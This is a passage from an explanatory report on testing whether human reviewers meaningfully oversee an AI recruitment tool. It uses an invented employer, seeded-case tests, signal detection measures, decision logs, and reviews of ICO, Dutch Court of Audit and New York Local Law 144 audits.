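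Laux's principles include justifying the arrangement with evidence, taking some decisions collectively, rotating outside auditors, letting people appeal, and publishing how oversight works. These principles can conflict. Replacing the auditor every year makes it harder for the provider to win auditors over, but gives each one less time to learn how the tool works. A second reviewer helps only if they judge independently, since two people who both defer to a red score will agree. Laux mainly had public bodies in mind. Appeals and outside checks matter more at a private employer, which has no voters to answer to.

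The invented employer could have someone outside recruitment choose which decisions to check, and send appeals to a reviewer in the other office. Neither measure implies that anyone is dishonest. The checks can also help conscientious reviewers by showing that they worked carefully on a case that went wrong.

### Who answers for what

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they had the power to affect it, knew enough about the situation and controlled their own actions. Several people can meet this test at once. The Dutch authority's draft makes a similar point about human intervention, that responsibility "should not lie with the assessor alone" (quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*).

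The table divides responsibility at the fictional employer by what each person controls. The system owner is the senior employee in charge of the tool in both offices.

| Role | Controls | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The decision on each application | Careless or prejudiced decisions, if they had the time, facts and authority to do better |
| Manager | Daily limits, cover, and suspension of the tool | Rushed reviews, pressure not to override, and failure to act on warnings |
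| System owner | The contract, the screen, training and updates | Known faults left in place, missing information, and use outside the provider's instructions |
| Board | Whether to use the tool, and the budget for overseeing it | Continuing after learning that there are too few reviewers or too many errors |

This table is meant to ensure that somebody inside the organisation has both the duty and the means to fix each kind of problem. It does not change the employer's legal responsibility as the deployer.

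The Australian guidance advises organisations to define each accountable person's authority and give them the resources they need. It also recommends that the person accountable for a system authorise its use in writing, based on test results. If the board made the system owner responsible for wrongful rejections but refused to pay for more than two reviewers, the system owner, like the recruiters, would take the blame for errors they had little power to prevent.

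Suppose the tool misses a certificate on the second page of a CV and a reviewer confirms the rejection. If the reviewer had 12 minutes and the whole CV, the reviewer is mainly responsible for the mistake. If they had 2.4 minutes because a colleague was ill and the manager had arranged no cover, the manager is responsible too. If the screen showed only the first page, the system owner should have had it changed. If the board had read the workload calculation and still kept only two reviewers, it chose conditions that made the mistake likely.

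## Testing and recording whether oversight works

Staffing, training and authority make good oversight possible, but they do not show that reviewers catch the system's errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check. An auditor can use a checklist that covers, for example, whether anyone has told the reviewers about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can observe reviewers at work and count how many wrong outputs they detect and correct. A checklist is cheap, but an auditor who relies on it may credit an organisation with effective oversight that nobody has tested. Observing reviewers costs more and requires people trained in experimental methods, and the results may not tell you much about a different task.

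So far, checklists for human oversight are more developed than tests of it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them. It lists seven for human oversight, such as confirming that a person can take control manually and that the logs are tamper-evident. All seven check procedures or features rather than how well a reviewer performs. For technical robustness, by contrast, the paper lists several tests.

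An employer needs to test its reviewers even when a checklist shows no problems. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest that an organisation could use a checklist first and run a test if the result is unclear. But the hiring manager in the ICO's case study, who only glanced at the candidates marked red, would easily pass most checklists.

### Two teams with the same override rate

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, because the software can count every change. An external audit of VioGén, a system that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS) says that such high agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about the officers' independent judgement. The rate alone doesn't show whether officers changed the right recommendations,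 because it could be the same whether they corrected all of VioGén's errors or none of them.

Reviewers with the same override rate can perform very differently. In an invented example, two teams each review an employer's 3,000 red scores, 150 of which are wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the team changed | 120 | 120 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong scores it corrected, out of 150 | 105 | 6 |
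| Detection rate | 70% | 4% |
| Right scores it changed, out of 2,850 | 15 | 114 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 4% |
| Suitable applicants it still rejected | 45 | 144 |

Team B changed right and wrong scores at the same rate, so it could not tell them apart and would have done equally well by choosing 120 applications at random.

Overall accuracy is not a much better measure. A recruiter who rejected all 3,000 applicants unread would make the right decision in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent for Team A and 91 per cent for Team B.

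*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard Team A did well, because it cut wrongful rejections from 150 to 45. The paper also describes a more demanding goal, in which people and the system together do better than either alone. Team A beat the tool's 95 per cent, but the employer would also need to know how well the reviewers decide without the tool. It could measure this using the applications with hidden colours in its redesigned process.

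### Ability and willingness to disagree

Team B might be careless, or it might lack the information to judge. Another team might spot most errors but be afraid to act on them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as finding tumours on scans, separates these two problems. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose applying it to oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They distinguish a reviewer's sensitivity, or ability to detect errors, from the reviewer's response bias, or readiness to report an error after seeing some evidence of one.

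The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For Team A, z is 0.52 for the detection rate and −2.56 for the false-alarm rate, so d′ is about 3.1. For Team B the two rates are equal, so d′ is 0.

Suppose every red application gives the reviewer some impression of how doubtful its score is. Wrong scores usually look more doubtful than right ones, but the two groups overlap. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, a 2019 paper, defines d′ as the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the groups overlap completely and the reviewer cannot tell wrong scores from right ones.

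A reviewer must also decide how doubtful a score has to look before they change it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold. In simplified form, it multiplies the ratio of right scores to wrong ones by the ratio of what is at stake in each:

best threshold = (right scores ÷ wrong scores) × (harm of a false alarm ÷ harm of a missed error)

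At the invented employer, the first ratio is 2,850 ÷ 150, or 19. If an unnecessary interview were as bad as a wrongful rejection, a reviewer should change a score only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong score as from a right one. If the employer considers a wrongful rejection ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 1.9. A team with Team A's sensitivity and this lower threshold would correct about 136 of the 150 wrong scores and change about 114 right ones. It would raise as many false alarms as Team B but correct the scores of 130 more suitable applicants.

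A false-alarm rate of 4 per cent can come from reviewers who cannot see the errors or from reviewers who sensibly give applicants the benefit of the doubt. The employer needs both rates to tell which. The calculation assumes that the reviewers' impressions follow two normal curves of equal width. Real impressions may not, so the employer should treat the 136 and 114 as illustrations, not targets.

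The distinction also helps an employer decide what to fix. If sensitivity is low, reviewers may need more time, better information or more training. If they can recognise errors but seldom act on them, a manager may be discouraging overrides. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement figures do not show whether a system's design has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

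### Running a seeded-case test

To calculate a detection rate, the employer must know which scores are wrong, and nobody knows this in ordinary work. The employer can therefore add seeded cases, whose scores it knows are wrong. Airport security has used a similar method, called threat image projection, for years. At unpredictable moments, software inserts realistic but fictional weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check, and tells them immediately whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends the idea for people who oversee automated decisions, because their attention tends to fade when errors are rare.

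The employer first has to settle the right answer for each test application. Two experienced recruiters from outside the review team could read each application separately, without seeing a colour, and keep it only if they reach the same conclusion. They need a written standard. *One note in three* (2026), which examined software that writes medical notes, found that the share of notes flagged as faulty rose from 28 to 97 per cent when only the review standard changed. Langer, Baum and Schlicker similarly argue that an organisation has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can say whether a reviewer detected an unfair output. Dropping the applications on which the recruiters disagree will leave few borderline cases in the test, so reviewers will probably do better on it than in their daily work.

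Next, it chooses the kinds of error to include. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal work, distinguishes errors in an output from omissions. A lawyer can look up an invented court case, but can find a real case that the software missed only by doing the research again, because nothing in the draft points to it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewing systems on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71, and the seven that no system caught were all omissions. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but the seeded errors should include omissions, such as a certificate that the tool missed, as well as scores that contradict the summary on the screen.

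Litvak also points out that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. An employer faces the same uncertainty and can reduce it by copying faults found in real applications. It should also add seeds with correct red scores, because otherwise anyone who recognised a seed would know to reverse its score.

Seeds have to stay rare, because reviewers who meet errors more often than usual might become more alert, which would make the result too favourable. If the employer added 60 wrong scores and 60 right ones in one month, the share of wrong scores in the red pile would rise from 5 per cent to almost 7. With 20 of each a month, or one of each per working day, the share would rise only to about 5.6 per cent.

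The test must not harm real applicants, so the employer should never put a false score on a live application. It can invent applications by adapting old ones, changing names, employers and dates, and leaving out careers unusual enough that someone might recognise the person. The software has to keep the invented applications out of rejection emails, interview lists and monthly statistics. Reviewing 40 of them a month at 12 minutes each takes eight hours, and real applicants will get less time unless the employer adds those hours to its staffing.

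Reviewers should know that tests take place, why, and who will see the results, but not which cases are seeds. The ICO's audit toolkit suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives a reviewer misleading information to make sure their input is meaningful. Running such tests without telling reviewers that they take place would damage trust once somebody found out. The employer must also choose when to give feedback. Immediate feedback teaches reviewers more, as in airport screening, but that training then affects their results on later seeds. Waiting until the end of the month gives a cleaner measurement.

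### How much sixty cases can show

Suppose reviewers catch 14 of the 20 wrong seeds in the first month, and 42 of 60 after three months. The detection rate is 70 per cent both times, but the second result is much more informative. The Wilson interval, a formula named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. At the usual 95 per cent level, where *p* is the share caught and *n* the number of seeds, it is approximately:

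(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

For 14 out of 20, the range is about 48 to 85 per cent, so the team might be missing more than half of the errors. For 42 out of 60, it is about 57 to 80 per cent. If the seeds resembled the 150 real errors, the reviewers would be correcting roughly 86 to 120 of them a month.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for seeded errors being easier to spot than real ones. It is also too narrow if most of the seeded errors test the same fault or go to the same reviewer.

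Sixty correctly scored seeds are too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. If reviewers changed none of them, the true rate could be as high as 6 per cent, or 171 of the 2,850 correct scores. A rate of zero also makes d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution* describes a standard correction, which adds a half to the number of cases changed and one to the total. With this correction, the false-alarm rate is 0.5 ÷ 61, or 0.8 per cent, and the detection rate is 42.5 ÷ 61, or 69.7 per cent. These rates give a d′ of about 2.9.

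### Second readings and appeals

A better way to count false alarms is to have someone else re-read every score the reviewers changed. With 120 changes a month, this takes 24 hours. The second reader would find 15 mistakes by Team A and 114 by Team B, which is enough to tell the teams apart without seeds. But re-reading only the changed scores cannot find errors that both the tool and the reviewer missed.

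Those are among the 2,880 red scores that each team upheld. To find them, the employer can give a random sample to a second reviewer who sees neither the colour nor the first decision. The EDPS calls this a parallel version of the "four-eyes principle" and notes that it prevents the first judgement from influencing the second. Unlike a seeded test, this check uses real applications with real errors. If it is done in the two days before the rejection emails go out, it can also prevent some wrongful rejections.

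Its weakness is that the errors are rare. In a sample of 300, the second reviewer would expect to find about five of Team A's missed errors. Five out of 300 is consistent with about 21 to 111 missed errors in the whole pile, so Team A's detection rate could be anywhere from about half to more than four-fifths. The sample would also take 60 hours to read, compared with 12 hours for 60 wrong seeds. The second reviewer makes mistakes too, so a third person needs to decide where the second reviewer and Team A disagree.

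Appeals cost least, but the people who appeal are not representative. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with user feedback: many people ignore requests for it, some do not know they can report a problem, and those who respond may be mainly the unhappy ones. If the Leeds office upheld more appeals than Rotterdam, its reviewers might be worse, or its rejection letters might explain decisions better. Appeals are more useful for learning what kinds of error occur, and each successful appeal can be the model for a new seed.

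| Method | What it measures best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases | Detection rate | Real errors unlike the seeds |
| Re-reading every override | False alarms | Errors that reviewers let through |
| Blind second review of a sample | Real errors that reviewers let through | Most errors, unless the sample is large |
| Appeals | Kinds of error that applicants can recognise | Errors affecting people who do not appeal |

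The invented employer would do best to combine seeds with re-reading every override, which would together take 32 hours a month, and to add a smaller blind sample to check whether the seeds resemble real errors. The ICO expects organisations to write down the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance before they test a system, and to report the results to senior management. It makes sense to do the same when testing the reviewers, because an employer that picks its sample size after seeing the first results can stop testing when they look good.

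### What to record for each decision

Investigators also need records of ordinary decisions. The AI Act requires deployers to keep automatic logs, which may contain some of what investigators need, but not the reviewer's reasons. The ICO expects organisations to log each override with the reasons for it, and to record what reviewers considered in reaching their final decisions. The invented employer should keep the same details when a reviewer upholds a score, because a reviewer who misses an error will uphold the wrong score.

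| Record | How it helps | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The score, the explanation and the CV on the screen, with the tool's version | An investigator can see the case as the reviewer saw it | Whether the reviewer looked at all of it |
| When the reviewer opened the CV and when they decided | Very fast decisions stand out | Whether they were reading in between |
| The reviewer's permissions and workload that day | It shows whether they could have changed the score | Whether a manager had discouraged them |
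| The reason, in the reviewer's own words | A second reader can compare it with the CV | Whether it was the real reason |
| Any change, and whether it took effect | It exposes reversals that the software ignored | Whether the change was right |
| Any error found later, how serious it was, and when and how it came to light | The employer learns how long errors go unnoticed | How many errors nobody has found |

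The last row adapts a proposal in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that AI companies record defects in their systems' work, along with the type of human review, how severe each defect was and how long it took to find.

### What a log cannot prove

Review times in a log can prove that a review was too short, as when someone rejects 30 people in a minute, but not that a longer review was careful. A reviewer who had an application open for 12 minutes may have read it carefully or been away from their desk.

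Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, explains why even a perfectly preserved log may not be enough to settle a legal question. If a court asks whether a person could have stopped an AI agent, the answer depends on whether that person had the authority to intervene and enough time to do so. A basic log records only what the agent did, when, and whether its permissions allowed it. Making the log tamper-evident shows whether anyone altered it later, but does not add the missing facts. The organisation also has to record who had the authority to intervene at that moment and how long they had to act.

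Janssen presents this as a minimum, because a record with all the right fields can still be incomplete or dishonest. Janssen has also designed an experiment in which panels of experts try to answer such questions from different kinds of record, but has not yet reported results. At the invented employer, the log might say that "the manager" could suspend the tool on a certain day. If the manager was on holiday and the deputy had no password, nobody could have suspended it.

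Records can show what happened to one applicant, while a seeded test estimates how often reviewers catch errors. An employer whose reviewers catch 70 per cent of seeded errors still cannot tell from that result whether a reviewer read a particular applicant's CV.

### Keeping track after the first test

A good test result may not hold months later, because the tool, the staff and the applications all change. A report by Rao and colleagues, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines how organisations monitor AI systems already in use. It draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, and sorts monitoring into six areas: whether the system works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects.

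The interaction between people and systems took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected it. Their report is mainly a catalogue of unsolved problems, with a focus on generative AI, so it does not explain how an employer can test its reviewers. But the invented employer would probably face two of the problems. First, organisations often lack reliable right answers to check a system's outputs against, because the answers arrive late, cost too much or do not exist, though seeded cases supply some. Second, logs tend to be scattered across systems. The employer might have the score in the provider's software, the reviewer's note in the recruitment database and the rejection in the email system, so each application needs one reference number that appears in all three.

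The workshops did not settle how often to monitor. Langer, Lazar and Baum also leave open whether an organisation should repeat its tests after every software update or change of staff. The invented employer can run its seeds all year, but should start a new count after each major update. If reviewers caught 80 per cent of the seeds before an update and 50 per cent after it, a combined figure of 65 per cent would not show the drop.

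### Testing without spying on staff

Records that help an investigator also describe employees at work, and data protection law protects reviewers as well as applicants. The employer therefore needs a clear purpose for each item it collects, a limit on who can see it and a date for deleting it. It can easily justify recording when a reviewer opens a CV, but would find it hard to justify recording every keystroke or filming the reviewer's face, because these would reveal little about whether the reviewer caught an error.

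Removing names gives reviewers only limited protection. According to research on AI agents cited by Rao and colleagues, timestamps and activity details can identify people even when an identifier does not. With eight reviewers and a rota on the wall, anyone at the employer could work out who rejected an applicant at 7.40 am.

Tests can also distort the behaviour they measure. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned Goodhart's law, the idea that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. If the employer paid a bonus for catching seeds, reviewers might warn each other about them or reverse every doubtful score. Both the detection rate and the number of false alarms would rise. Reviewers who feel watched may also conclude that agreeing with the tool is safer.

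Each reviewer also sees too few wrong seeds to be ranked fairly. Sixty wrong seeds shared among eight reviewers give each of them seven or eight. A reviewer who caught five out of seven could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 36 to 92 per cent, so a league table would mostly reflect luck. The employer should report results for the whole team, keep them out of pay and appraisals, and give individuals their own results privately for training.

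However, team averages can hide one poor reviewer. Seven reviewers who each caught 80 per cent of errors and one who caught none would average 70 per cent. The ICO expects organisations to be able to review decisions again in case there is "one rogue human reviewer". The employer could therefore agree with staff in advance that it will look at one person's records only when there is a strong warning sign, such as rejecting 30 applicants in a day without opening a CV. Someone outside the team should then re-read a sample of the reviewer's decisions and check the reviewer's working conditions before anyone draws a conclusion.

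## What past audits and regulator-run trials show

Outside auditors have examined recruitment tools and government algorithms for several years, but they have rarely tested the people who review the output. An employer planning its own audit can still learn from these audits, because some organisations changed their practices after being audited, while other audits produced little except documents.

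### The ICO's audit of recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited companies that develop or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job applicants. The companies agreed to be audited. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the auditors read policies and design documents and interviewed the staff responsible for privacy and for the technology. They covered ten areas, from security to human review, and judged the companies against UK data protection law.

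This access let them compare companies' published statements with their actual practice. One company said in its privacy information that it kept candidates' profiles for a year, but it restarted the year whenever a profile was updated, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, or guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names. One provider launched its tool without a planned accuracy test because it considered the tool "at least better than random".

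The auditors also looked at human review, mainly at the procedures for it. Most providers had a person check outputs at some point, often by sampling. Where the checks were informal, the staff doing them were typically untrained and inconsistent. One company did not check its search results at all. It relied on recruiters to report unsuitable candidates, but had not made this clear to them or given them a way to do it. Better providers looked for faults in the scoring by studying the grades that recruiters had changed.

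The ICO recommended that managers sample and check the human reviews, but its auditors do not appear to have given any reviewer a case with a known error. They also examined providers rather than employers, so they could not see what hiring managers did with the scores. The ICO learned this only later, when it spoke to employers.

The audit produced 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97 per cent of them in full and the rest in part. The ICO then went back to some companies that still had significant risks and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards" the changes, which does not mean they had finished. At the same time, the ICO (2024) published questions for employers to ask before buying a tool.

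The published report calls the companies in its case studies "Organisation A", so an employer that reads about the endless database cannot tell whether its own supplier kept it.

Some providers had completed their data protection impact assessments only just before the auditors arrived. The upcoming audit may have prompted them to do so, but not necessarily to change their tools. Another company had not reviewed its assessments since 2019, despite several significant changes to its product.

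### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, has a legal mandate to examine central government and the public bodies attached to it. In May 2022 it published the results of tests on nine algorithms, each used by a different organisation. It had written the criteria a year earlier in consultation with government bodies, which had no common set of basic requirements. The criteria covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics.

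According to the full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) looked for algorithms to audit that had a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of misuse, and left out any that were still in a pilot. The Court therefore warns against drawing conclusions about the whole government from its results.

The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Three met all the basic requirements, including the system that helps to decide whether people are medically fit to drive. Six organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The office responsible for identity documents had outsourced its software for checking passport photographs and could not verify for itself that the software assessed them correctly.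 The police did not check for bias in their Crime Anticipation System, which predicted where and when crime was likely.

The Court closely studied the human role for only one algorithm, which assessed businesses' applications for financial support during the pandemic. The algorithm approved low-risk applications automatically, and the money arrived within five days. An official examined the high-risk ones, could ask for more information, and then decided. The Court learned this from interviews and documents, which can show when an official gets involved but not how many of the algorithm's mistakes the official corrects.

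### What happened after the Dutch audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit named every organisation and sent its report to both houses of parliament, so ministers had to respond in public. State secretary van Huffelen (2022) promised to discuss the risk assessments and bias checks with each organisation and to write to parliament before the summer recess. The police and the migration service were less receptive, and the Court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called their responses "particularly worrying".

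A month later, the justice minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that the police had been asked to tighten their procedures for recording bias checks. A police working group was also following up the Court's recommendations.

The police nevertheless used the Crime Anticipation System for another three and a half years. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* entry records that they began phasing it out on 1 December 2025, after their own evaluation. In a written reply to an MP, the justice minister, Van Weel, said it was being phased out because its exact operational value had been unclear, it no longer met current standards, and fixing it would have taken more effort than it was worth (El Abassi and Van Weel, 2026, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*).

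Van Weel does not mention the Court's audit in his answers. It may have contributed to the decision, since the police had started testing their algorithms more systematically in the meantime, but Amnesty International had also criticised the system. The timing alone does not show which of these mattered.

The Court has kept returning to the subject. In 2024 it surveyed the government's use of AI and counted 433 systems in use or tested. The government had not properly assessed the dangers of about half, and only 5 per cent were in the public register (DutchNews.nl, *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk*, 2024). The Court has also been examining three algorithms a year in its annual audit, as the government confirmed in a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). Its report on the justice ministry's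 2025 accounts has a section on another police algorithm, iTrechter (Algemene Rekenkamer). Expecting another audit gives an organisation a reason to do more than promise improvements, although the police kept using their crime predictions for years under these conditions.

The Court also pointed out that switching an algorithm off has risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, civil servants had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

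### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to pay an independent auditor for a bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or how often it gives them a high score. It reports an "impact ratio" for each group, which is that group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor result and continue to use the tool.

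Few employers published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if looking for a job, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has judged its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. Wright and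 colleagues call this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply.

Human oversight is part of this problem because an employer can use it as a reason to avoid an audit. Suppose the invented employer also recruited in New York. Its recruiters look only at the colour, so the law would cover its tool. If the employer told them to give the CV at least as much weight as the colour, it could decide that the tool was exempt. Nobody would have tested whether the recruiters reviewed anything, and they might go on rejecting red applications unread without anyone outside the company knowing.

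Employers also had a reason to hide bad results, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue for discrimination. Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market do worse than that, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. This is consistent with employers publishing mainly good results, though Wright and colleagues could not prove that they did.

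### What the published audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two.

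Many audits lacked data on applicants' sex or ethnicity, which can change the result. In an invented example, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.9. If the tool also rejected 40 women who had not stated their sex, the true selection rate for women would be 45 out of 140, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues found that allowing for missing data of this kind could often bring the tools' ratios below 0.8.

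The measure for scoring tools also poorly matches how employers use them. It counts how many people in each group score above the median. If a company interviews only the top 5 per cent, men and women could be equally likely to score above the median even though men get nearly all the interviews.

Even a perfect bias audit would reveal little about the 150 suitable applicants whom the invented employer's tool wrongly marks red. If the errors fell evenly across groups, every impact ratio could be 1 and the audit would miss all 150. The audit also would not test the recruiters. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that describes audits of a single tool as incomplete because hiring usually combines several tools with human decisions.

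### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek fines of up to $1,500 per day for each violation, or almost $550,000 for one that lasts a year. It relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but the complaints system barely worked.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's public helpline with test complaints. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

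The department had also checked 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. The department had a written procedure for these checks and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so the checks could not identify employers that had not published one.

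The department agreed to carry out 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to investigate why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also did not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the extent of non-compliance is hard to judge when employers decide whether the law applies to them.

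The law did change some behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York while still using them elsewhere. Applicants in New York may have benefited, but nobody has shown that human recruiters treated them more fairly.

### Trials under a regulator's supervision

A regulator can also get involved before an organisation puts a system into general use. In Britain, the FCA runs AI Live Testing for financial firms that are ready to try a system in real conditions. Firms apply to join, and the regulator and a technical contractor help them plan the test. A first group, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, joined in late 2025, and a second was due to start in April 2026.

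The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has run a similar scheme, the AI Airlock, since 2024. It tests medical AI products that raise questions the existing rules do not answer well, such as how to detect invented statements in generated text or how to monitor a product once hospitals are using it. The pilot covered four products, and a second phase with seven was due to run until spring 2026. Taking part does not count as approval. The regulator uses the results to improve its guidance, so a trial can succeed even if the product performs badly.

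The EU AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings where providers develop or test a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Each member state had until 2 August 2026 to set one up, alone or with other countries, but the 2026 amendments extended the deadline into 2027. Spain ran an early pilot, which led to the Spanish supervisory agency's guide to human oversight.

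Providers that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, though they remain liable for any damage they cause. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which other authorities must take into account favourably when they assess the system. The public can read the report only if both the provider and the authority agree.

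Providers of high-risk systems such as recruitment tools can also test them in real conditions outside a sandbox, under Article 60. They need a plan, approval from the market surveillance authority and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. In some countries, the test counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. A test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. The people overseeing the test must have suitable qualifications, training and authority, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

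These conditions have the same gap as the Act's ordinary oversight rules. A trial of the invented employer's tool could satisfy Article 60 without establishing the recruiters' detection rate. Neither British regulator seems to have published such a rate from its trials. A supervised trial would be a good place to measure it, because the system is already running on a limited scale and the regulator could ask for the plan to include seeded cases.

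### What went with changed behaviour

| | ICO | Netherlands Court of Audit | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided what to examine | The ICO, with the companies' consent | The Court, according to risk | Each employer |
| Access | Staff, policies and design documents | Staff, documents and the Court's own criteria | Auditors depended on data from employers and providers |
| Publication | One report without company names | Every organisation named | A summary on the employer's own website |
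| Follow-up | Return to companies with serious risks | Parliament and later audits | Mostly complaints |
| Sanction | None for taking part, though the ICO can fine | None directly | Fines, rarely used |
| Known changes | Companies accepted every recommendation, at least in part | Ministers acted; police ended one system years later | Few audits published; one employer stopped using tools in the city |

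The audits by the ICO and the Court had better access than the New York ones and were followed by checks on what the organisations had done. New York had the most explicit penalty, a fine of $1,500 a day, but employers could decide that the law did not apply to them. They also had little reason to expect an inspection, which made the fine a weak deterrent.

Three cases are too few to show which feature made the difference. The companies the ICO audited had volunteered, so they may have been unusually willing to improve. The Court examined public bodies, which answer to ministers in a way that private employers do not. The outcomes in the last row are also not directly comparable, since accepting a recommendation is much easier than withdrawing a system. None of the three audits measured how many people got a better decision as a result.

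Publication can also make organisations less open. Companies might have shown the ICO less if they had expected the report to name them, and New York employers had a legal reason to keep poor results to themselves. The invented employer could give its auditor full access and agree beforehand which results it will publish, including the bad ones. If it decided after seeing the results, it would be tempted to withhold the bad ones, as the New York employers were.

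### Do audits lend credit to bad systems?

Critics worry that an audit can make a poor system look trustworthy, which some call "audit washing". Gerchick and colleagues list related concerns, including auditors who become too close to the companies that pay them and who choose the data that give the best result. When Local Law 144 took effect, some news outlets wrongly reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". A job applicant who read those reports might have trusted a tool with a poor impact ratio, or one whose auditor had no data on a large share of applicants.

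This resembles Green's objection to relying on human reviewers, and the two kinds of reassurance can support each other. An employer might tell applicants that an independent auditor has examined its tool and that a recruiter makes every decision, even though nobody has tested the recruiter.

Audits have also exposed bad systems. Without the ICO's auditors, one company could have gone on telling candidates that it kept their data for a year when it actually kept it indefinitely. The Netherlands Court of Audit told parliament that six of nine algorithms had failed, a finding that did not lend credibility to the organisations using them. Without audits, the public would have to rely on what providers and deployers say about themselves.

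This reply works for audits that an organisation can fail and whose results people can read, but it helps little with a bias audit that has no pass mark or a favourable sandbox exit report that stays confidential. The Dutch case also shows that publishing a failure may not stop an organisation from using the system.

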